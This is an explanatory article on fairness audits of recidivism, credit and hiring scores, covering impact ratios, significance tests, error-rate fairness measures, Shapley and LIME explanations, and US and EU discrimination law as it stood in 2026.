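# Fairness audits in criminal justice, credit and hiring: how explanation methods are used and what they can show

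## Scores, fairness measures and explanation methods

A fairness audit is a documented test of whether a decision system treats legally protected groups differently, and why. Courts use statistical scores in deciding whom to release before trial, lenders in deciding who gets a loan, and employers in choosing whom to interview. Discrimination law forbids basing certain decisions in these areas on a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. In some places it also restricts disparate impact, the US term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

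Measuring a difference between groups takes little more than counting. Finding its cause is harder, because many scores come from models with hundreds of inputs, and because other inputs can act as proxies for a protected characteristic even after it is deleted from the data. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a postcode carries much of the same information as race. Auditors have therefore borrowed explanation methods from machine learning. These methods identify which inputs drove a model's output, or what change in the inputs would have altered it. Engineers often design them for their own use, to find and correct faults in models, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of policy case studies from the United States and Europe.

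### How a score becomes a decision

Developers produce recidivism scores, credit scores and hiring recommendations in the same way. They gather records of past cases with known outcomes, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the other facts in the record, and apply the model to new people.

A recidivism score is based on records of people the police arrested earlier, including their age, previous arrests and sometimes their answers to a questionnaire. The outcome it predicts is usually a new arrest within a fixed period, often two years. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, gives the prediction as a number from 1 to 10. A credit score is based on the repayment history of earlier borrowers, and safer borrowers get more points. In hiring, software may compare applicants' résumés or test answers with those of people the employer previously hired or rated well. Employers also use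 such tools after hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, lists performance evaluation, promotion and termination among the uses.

The recorded outcome is often a proxy for the outcome of interest. An arrest is not the same as an offence, and a recruiter's past choices may have been biased.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. A lender may refuse everyone below 600 points, and a court may treat everyone at 7 or above as high risk. An employer may interview the 50 candidates with the highest scores, so the threshold depends on who applies. If a lender raises its threshold, it refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to fewer who would have defaulted. Refusal rates will also rise by different amounts for two groups with different spreads of scores, even though the model is unchanged.

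### Auditors and their access

Internal auditors work for the company that built or uses the system. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US banking regulators urged banks to set up independent internal teams with enough influence to force changes in a model. Without such independence, internal audits are weak because, as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes, a developer that audits itself produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it. A hired auditor is an outside firm, but the company being audited usually pays it and sets by contract what it may examine. Regulators can demand records that no other outsider sees. Academics and journalists are independent of the company but normally have the least access to information.

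An auditor's level of access determines what an audit can establish. An auditor with only the outputs knows each person's group and the decision they received, and can compare how often each group receives a favourable decision. Query access lets the auditor submit real or invented cases and read the scores, so they can change one entry on an application and resubmit it. Full access adds the model itself and the data the developer used to build it. Legislatures can require some of this openness. Idaho's law H118, for example, sets broad transparency requirements for the models and data behind pretrial risk assessments. Even with full access, an auditor may lack data on race, because many organisations never record it for the people they score.

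### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 48 of 120 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, and the first group's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, and this employer's ratio is below that threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group.

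A ratio alone leaves open whether chance produced the gap. For that, auditors use a two-sample test of significance. It starts from the assumption that both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. On that assumption, as Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* explains, the two observed rates are estimates of a single proportion, and the best estimate of it pools the groups: 108 selected out of 220, or 0.491. The auditor then divides the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance would produce:

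$$z=\frac{0.60-0.40}{\sqrt{0.491\times 0.509\times\left(\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}=\frac{0.20}{0.0677}=2.95$$

If the groups had equal chances, a gap this large in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. By convention, auditors call a difference significant when this probability is below 5 in 100, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2. The test is therefore called the "2 standard deviation test". DCI Consulting Group (2010) lists it and Fisher's exact test as the two most commonly used tests. Fisher's test calculates the probability exactly and is better suited to small numbers.

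The ratio and the test can disagree, and the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a commentary on the guidelines, gives an example in each direction. The table below lists both examples with the employer above and adds *z* for each case. The third row assumes 1,000 people in each group.

| Case | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 120 against 60 of 100 | 40% and 60% | 0.67 | 2.95 |
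| 1 of 10 women against 3 of 20 men | 10% and 15% | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Ban on applicants with an arrest record, Hispanic against non-Hispanic white | 90% and 96% | 0.94 | 5.26 |

The employer who hired one woman and three men has the same impact ratio as the employer who made 108 selections. But if the first employer had hired two women and two men, women would have had the higher selection rate, so the agencies would not ask it to prove its procedure valid unless there was other evidence of adverse impact. The arrest-record ban comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still treat it as having an adverse impact, because the figures in their illustration come from national statistics and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The gap between groups looks modest when selections are compared and much larger when rejections are compared, so an auditor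 should report both ratios.

The agencies relied mainly on the ratio because, as the EEOC explains, a significance test on a small sample will often fail to confirm even a large real difference. They saw the rule as a way for an enforcement agency to decide where to look first, and rejected the reading that it tolerates 20 per cent discrimination.

The guidelines' standing in US law changed during 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its hiring regulations through an interim rule, and the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* ended the version for federal contractors from 26 October. By October,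 the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes do not affect the arithmetic, but an auditor who cites the rule as a federal standard needs to give a date.

### Errors and calibration

Selection rates do not measure whether the decisions were right. When the outcome later becomes known, an auditor can compare it with the score. In the invented figures below, a recidivism score sorted 100 people in each of two groups into high and low risk.

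| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 10 | 16 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 40 | 64 |

The false positive rate is the share of people rated high risk among those who did not reoffend. It is 20 of 60 (33 per cent) in group A and 8 of 72 (11 per cent) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people rated low risk among those who reoffended. It is 10 of 40 (25 per cent) in group A and 16 of 28 (57 per cent) in group B. Both differences put group A at a disadvantage.

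Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who went on to reoffend. Here it is 60 per cent in both groups (30 of 50 and 12 of 20). A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. The score in this example has only two levels, high and low, and it is calibrated because the reoffending rate at the low level is also the same in both groups, at 20 per cent.

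Each measure has a matching definition of fairness. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) sets out the usual definitions. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. The score in the table satisfies predictive parity and calibration but fails statistical parity and equalized odds.

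No adjustment of the model will bring all of them into line. In group A 40 per cent reoffended and in group B 28 per cent, and when such base rates differ, Popoola and Sheppard report, statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration cannot hold together. Part of the reason is plain arithmetic. Write *b* for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then, in any such table,

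$$\text{FPR}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates (*b*), their false positive rates must differ. An auditor who reports that a score is "fair" should therefore name the measure they chose.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Fairness measures show that groups fare differently. Explanation methods start from the inputs. A lender with a very small model will serve for all of them. Its score depends on annual income in thousands of dollars, *I*, and the number of late payments in the past year, *L*:

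$$\text{score}=560+2I-60L+0.5\,I L$$

The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the other. A late payment lowers the score by 40 points at an income of $40,000 and by 30 points at $60,000. The lender approves loans for scores of 600 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two late payments scores 560, so the lender rejects the application.

**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the difference between a score and a reference score. Take as the reference point a customer who earns 60,000 dollars and has never paid late. That customer scores 680, so there are 120 lost points to divide between the two inputs. The auditor switches the inputs from the customer's values to the applicant's, one at a time:

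| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 680 |
| Income only | 640 |
| Late payments only | 620 |
| Both | 560 |

If income changes first, the score falls by 40 points, and the late payments then lower it by the remaining 80. If the late payments change first, they lower it by 60, and income lowers it by another 60. Each factor's contribution depends on the order because the two interact, and neither order is better justified. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. It averages each factor's contribution over all orders, so income gets −50 and late payments get −70, which add up to the full −120.

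For any number of inputs *n*, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that the auditor has already switched, and *v(S)* is the score at that point. The term in brackets is the change in the score when input *i* is switched next. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, as in the hand calculation. Ten inputs can be switched in more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP, the family of attribution methods built on this formula, relies on shortcuts and estimates.

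In practice the reference point is usually a whole population, and analysts handle the inputs outside *S* in two ways. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, fill them in with values from other people in the data and average the resulting scores. Popoola and Sheppard's definition instead averages over people who share the applicant's values on the inputs in *S*. The two methods agree when inputs are unrelated, but they can give different shares for the same person and model when inputs are correlated, as income and postcode are.

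**LIME**, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs near that case. The software generates hypothetical applicants similar to the real one, obtains their scores and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to the closest applicants. In an example with four hypothetical applicants, the two with incomes of 38,000 dollars score 595 with one late payment and 513 with three. The two with incomes of 42,000 dollars score 605 and 527. The best-fitting formula adds 3 points for each extra thousand dollars of income and subtracts 40 for each late payment. These are rates of change around this applicant, calculated without a reference customer.

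**A counterfactual explanation** states what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. With one late payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored exactly 600 and received the loan. With two late payments and an income just over 53,300 dollars, the applicant would also have received it. Any refusal has many such explanations, including ones that combine changes to income and late payments, and the usual practice is to look for the smallest change. To compare the size of changes, somebody has to decide how many dollars of income count for as much as one late payment.

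**An interpretable model** is simple enough for a reader to check its whole calculation. The lender's formula is one example, since it calculates the applicant's score as 560 + 80 − 120 + 40 = 560. A lender who wanted a simpler model could drop the interaction and use a points card that starts at 560, adds 2 points per thousand dollars of income and subtracts 40 per late payment. The card also gives the applicant 560 and the reference customer 680. Compared with that customer, the applicant loses 40 points for income and 80 for late payments, regardless of which is considered first. The other three methods are for models that nobody can read this way, such as one that adds up the results of several hundred decision trees.

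### Matching the methods to audit questions

An auditor who wants to know which inputs drive a score can use feature attribution, LIME or, if the lender has one, the interpretable model itself. Attribution and LIME need only query access, but attribution against a population also needs data on that population. The two methods' numbers mean different things. Attribution's −70 for late payments is that input's share of the difference between the applicant's score and a reference customer's, while LIME's −40 is the approximate effect of one more late payment for someone in the applicant's position.

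US creditors must send applicants they refuse an adverse action notice giving the specific main reasons. Ranking the attributions would put late payments first and income second. A counterfactual explanation is closer to advice, since it names a change that would have been enough for approval. The points card shows the lender's actual calculation, so no separate explanation method is needed.

To explain a gap between groups, which neither exercise does, an auditor can average each feature's attributions within each group and compare them. Suppose that, against the same reference customer, income lowers women's scores by an average of 45 points and men's by 15, while late payments lower them by 20 and 30. Women then average 65 points below the reference and men 45. Income contributes 30 points to the 20-point gap, and late payments contribute −10. The parts always sum to the gap because each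 person's attributions sum to that person's distance from the reference.

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the SHAP software's documentation, splits the gap between men's and women's scores into contributions from each model input. It uses 10,000 simulated borrowers whose true risk of default is unrelated to sex. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes by up to 30,000 dollars, the model rates women as riskier and the decomposition attributes the gap to reported income. In another run, women's job histories and defaults are both under-reported. The two errors cancel out in the overall gap, but both still appear in the input-by-input figures. The tutorial also suggests a counterintuitive diagnostic step, which is to add sex as a model input. The part of the gap caused by faulty default records is then attributed to sex, while the part caused by faulty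 job histories is still attributed to job history. In these examples, the errors were deliberately built into the data. The tutorial acknowledges that with real borrowers, the chart would look the same whether women's incomes were under-reported or women really earned less.

Begley and colleagues build the group comparison into the Shapley formula. They replace the score with the score divided by the share of the population that belongs to the person's group, with a minus sign for one of the two groups. The average of that quantity over everyone equals the difference between the groups' mean scores, so the Shapley values divide up the gap between the groups. They tested the method on US census data, with a model that predicts who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and then retrained the model to stop it using sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women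 only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98 per cent of the test cases. The attribution had shifted to marital status and family relationship, both proxies for sex. An auditor who looked only at the attribution for sex would have thought the problem was solved, although the sum of all the attributions still equalled the gap.

Later work divides the gap in other ways. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) first divides a fairness measure between the groups, then splits each group's share among the inputs. It confirms mathematically what the SHAP tutorial showed, that large contributions from individual inputs can cancel out and leave no overall gap. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of such techniques, points out that splitting a gap among inputs ignores how one input may cause another, as when job history affects income. A method called FACTS therefore assigns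 shares to causal paths, the chains of influence that run from the protected characteristic through other inputs to the decision.

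## What discrimination law asks an audit to show

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and each requires different evidence. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, and the idea comes from employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

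Since April 2025, US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Private plaintiffs can still sue under it in employment and housing, many states have their own versions, and European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination.

### Disparate treatment

The simplest case is a model that takes sex or race as an input. An auditor with query access can change that input and see whether the score changes. This test comes close to the usual legal question of whether the decision would have been different without the characteristic.

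Few organisations still feed race into a score, so disputes tend to be about proxies for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, amended Regulation B in 2026 to address proxies. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that wording, neutral criteria break the law only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. Feature attribution can show that a score depends heavily on postcode, but to find out why the lender included it, an auditor needs design documents, internal messages and the test results that managers saw before launch.

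A machine learning model trained on past hiring decisions may mark down graduates of women's colleges without any employee intending the penalty or knowing about it. Disparate impact covers this situation because the plaintiff does not have to prove intent.

### Disparate impact, element by element

A Title VII claim has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel set out in its June 2026 opinion. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. The table splits the first step in two.

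| Element | What a usual audit supplies | What an explanation method could add | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific practice | Results for the whole tool | The inputs that contribute most to the gap | Whether a court would treat one input as a practice |
| A disparity in the relevant pool | Selection rates and impact ratios for the people scored | A breakdown of the gap by input | Whether these are the right people to compare, and why their inputs differ |
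| A justification | Usually nothing | A list of inputs that the employer or lender has to defend | Whether those inputs predict good work or repayment |
| A less discriminatory alternative | Usually nothing | Candidates for removal or replacement | Whether a retrained model would work as well with a smaller gap |

Courts were dealing with disputes over the first element long before machine learning. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers filled most of the jobs on an Alaskan salmon company's cannery lines, and white workers filled most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough and that the plaintiffs had to identify the hiring practice that produced it. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but added an exception that lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts cannot be separated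 for analysis.

A model with hundreds of interacting inputs seems likely to qualify for the exception. Explanation methods could help either side. A plaintiff can use an attribution to single out one input, and an employer can use the same attribution to argue that the elements are separable, so the plaintiff must prove the case input by input. The two sides could also produce different breakdowns of the same model, because attributions vary with the reference point and with how correlated inputs are handled.

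The statistics in *Wards Cove* also compared the wrong people, since the racial make-up of one set of jobs is weak evidence of who was qualified and available for another. The relevant pool is normally the qualified applicants for the job in dispute. Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs. For the first it selects 10 of 100 women and 2 of 20 men, which is 10 per cent of each. For the second it selects 10 of 20 women and 50 of 100 men, which is half of each. Combining the jobs gives selection rates of 17 per cent for women and 43 per cent for men, an impact ratio of 0.38, even though the rates were equal for each job. An auditor should choose the pool before calculating anything and use it for the attributions too. Otherwise the attributions may explain a different gap from the one in dispute.

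Causation is harder to show. If women's lower incomes account for a gap in loan approvals, one can say that the lender's use of income caused the gap or that the labour market did. *Griggs* suggests the first answer, since the Court knew that segregated schooling had caused the difference in test results and still held the company responsible for using the test. The Office of Legal Counsel leans toward the second and wants proof that the practice itself, rather than external factors, caused the disparity. An attribution that assigns the gap to income is compatible with both answers.

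The 1978 Uniform Guidelines let an employer justify a test with evidence that its scores correlate with job performance, that it samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34, 19 and 25 "essential" documentation requirements for these three kinds of evidence, respectively, and concluded that the whole scheme is unlawful. In its view, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

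An attribution shows how much a model relies on an input, but finding out whether that input predicts good work requires data on job performance. A model trained on recruiters' past choices may reproduce them accurately and still have no demonstrated relation to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

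Which alternatives qualify depends on how much loss of performance the law tolerates. Suppose a lender's model approves 52 per cent of Black applicants and 70 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.74, and its borrowers default at a rate of 4.0 per cent. A retrained version raises the ratio to 0.86 and the default rate to 4.1 per cent. Under the commentary to the old Regulation B, the test was whether less disparate means could "reasonably" meet the lender's need equally well, which leaves room to argue for the second model. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the equivalent step in employment law, an alternative fails if it costs more or works less well, or if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Explanation methods can suggest which inputs to try replacing, but comparing the models requires building and testing the alternative, which is part of the audit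 workflow described later.

### Two cases in which the ratio was misleading

An impact ratio alone neither proves a violation nor rules one out. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white ones, or 23 and 14 per cent of those who had taken the test. An audit of the final results would have found that Black candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this result was no defence to a claim by the Black candidates who had been excluded by the test.

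In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, had engaged in disparate treatment by discarding the results of a promotion exam for fire captains because of race. The pass rate was 64 per cent for white candidates and 37.5 per cent for both Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Court agreed that the ratio was low enough to begin a disparate-impact case. But the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost one, since the exam was job-related and nobody had shown an equally valid alternative.

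One proposed alternative was to weight the written part at 30 per cent and the oral part at 70, instead of 60 and 40, which would have brought more Black candidates into consideration. The Court saw no evidence that the new weights would measure ability equally well. It added that reweighting the results afterwards could breach Title VII's separate ban on altering test scores by race. That ban also covers using different cut-off scores for different groups, which would be the most direct way to repair a hiring model.

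### Employment law after the federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups that opposes the order, says it also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift orders already won. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so later changes have come through agency rules and decisions about which cases to bring.

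The main change in employment is the June 2026 opinion, in which the Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Neither treats it as a court ruling. Zheliabovskii (2026) reported in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that Title VII is unchanged and individuals can still sue.

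On 6 July, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. On 28 October, it voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance that cautioned employers against relying on arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An employer that bans applicants with arrest records now faces less risk of enforcement by the agency, but a rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim.

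The best-known private case over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, rests largely on age. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its platform. In July 2024 the court let disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 it allowed applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of a collective age claim and to join it. In these rulings the court addressed who can sue and be sued, and did not find that the software discriminates.

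The June 2026 opinion leaves the Age Discrimination in Employment Act aside because age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race. But age claims have other limits. An employer can defend against one by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot defeat that defence by offering a less discriminatory alternative. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring age-based impact claims, though the appeals court that covers California is not one of them.

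### Credit, housing and criminal justice

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The CFPB removed that test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency starts with the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. In the 2015 *Inclusive Communities* case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, explaining that discrimination statutes cover such claims when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and when that reading fits their purpose. The CFPB found no reference to consequences in ECOA. The old rule had relied entirely on legislative history, chiefly committee reports on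 the 1976 amendments to ECOA, which the agency considered too weak to outweigh the text.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Consumer advocates replied that *Griggs* had used the same phrase, "on the basis of", to describe disparate impact, and that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. They also argued that because courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider whether a violation was intentional, some violations must be unintentional. This is weaker support for disparate impact liability than it seems, because a lender can also violate ECOA unintentionally by failing to send a required notice.

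The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to have the rule annulled. Its complaint, as NCLC describes it, alleges that the rule contradicts the statute, that the agency did a flawed cost-benefit analysis and skipped a required small-business review, and that its acting director had no authority to act. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower can still argue that ECOA itself covers disparate impact.

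Protection is firmer for mortgages and other home-secured loans, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* still governs the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn that decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, NCLC advises consumers to turn to state law. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices some lenders, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. It argued that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

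Federal law protects people less against discrimination in recidivism scoring than in credit or hiring. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies that receive federal money, including many courts and police forces, but the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. A large difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants may therefore be strong evidence that a tool is bad without violating federal law.

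### State law

State laws fill part of the gap. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Order 14281 also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

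Under California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since 1 October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the test was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools but sets no impact ratio that a tool must meet.

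The text of Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in lending, hiring and other major decisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and considered further revisions in their 2026 session. Anyone relying on the act would need to check which version applied on the date of the decision.

### The dispute over disparate impact

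Opponents mainly argue that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to consider race. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that wants to be safe will adjust its practices until the results look balanced. New Haven did roughly that, but the Supreme Court ruled against the city under existing law, which suggests that the law already limited such adjustments. The Office replies that the case shows the pressure affects even employers that would have won a suit over unequal results. There is less evidence of this pressure in lending. Critics of the CFPB's rule complained that its proposal gave no example of a lender considering race to avoid liability, and added that lenders, unlike employers filling a post, do not have a fixed number of places to fill.

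Supporters of disparate impact reply that intent is hard to prove and that automated systems make it harder. Burrows warns of systems that reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy, as industry commenters told the CFPB, but it does not help applicants whom a model disadvantages through a pattern that nobody chose. For learned models, this gap is the best reason to keep some form of disparate impact. Most of the practical disagreement is about how strict the justification test should be, which the gap does not settle.

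### Indirect discrimination and the EU's AI Act

EU law applies similar tests in a different order. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the employer or lender. Because the means must be necessary, the defendant has to explain why a less harmful method would not work. In the United States, the plaintiff has to show that such a method would work.

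The EU has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British rule protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, which 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women had completed. The Court of Justice thought that gap, a ratio of 0.89, too small on its face to indicate discrimination, but said that a small gap could count if it persisted over a long period. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that an employer with a pay system nobody can understand must prove it fair once women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. EU directives prohibit race and sex discrimination in both work and services such as credit, but prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work.

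The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds procedural duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, systems that assess creditworthiness, systems that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Public bodies and users of credit scores must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deferred them to 2 December 2027. The discrimination directives already apply, so an employer whose software disadvantages women cannot rely on the delay.

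### Testing without protected data

To measure any of these gaps, auditors need to know who belongs to which group, but the law often discourages organisations from collecting that information. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for a credit card or car loan about their race, although mortgage lenders must collect it for monitoring. The 2026 rule did not change these provisions. Where race is not recorded, auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may lawfully use such proxy analysis to check their compliance.

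Estimating which group applicants belong to can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another, a ratio of 0.71. If one person in five in each estimated group belongs to the other, and these errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates become 54 and 66 per cent. The measured ratio is then 0.82, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

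US employers usually have better records, but the federal requirements behind them are weakening. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending employers' annual reports on workforce race and sex, along with the related record-keeping (IFEBP, *EEOC Proposes Rescission of Annual Data Reporting; Comments Requested*, 2026). In May, the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) had advised members to keep collecting the data because the Uniform Guidelines separately require enough records to assess disparate impact. The EEOC plans to withdraw those guidelines, which would remove that reason.

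EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data that organisations may process only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditors can test for them more easily. The AI Act as passed in 2024 let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 revises this legal basis. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the regulation sought to extend the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to AI outside the high-risk class.

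If an organisation has the data and its test finds a gap, the test creates a record that the organisation knew about it. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. On that view, a company can compare several models and choose one with a smaller gap before any applicant relies on the results. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Two weeks after the Office's opinion appeared, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that it can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. An employer that stops testing is still at risk, because a rejected applicant who sues can demand the hiring records and calculate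 the ratios from them.

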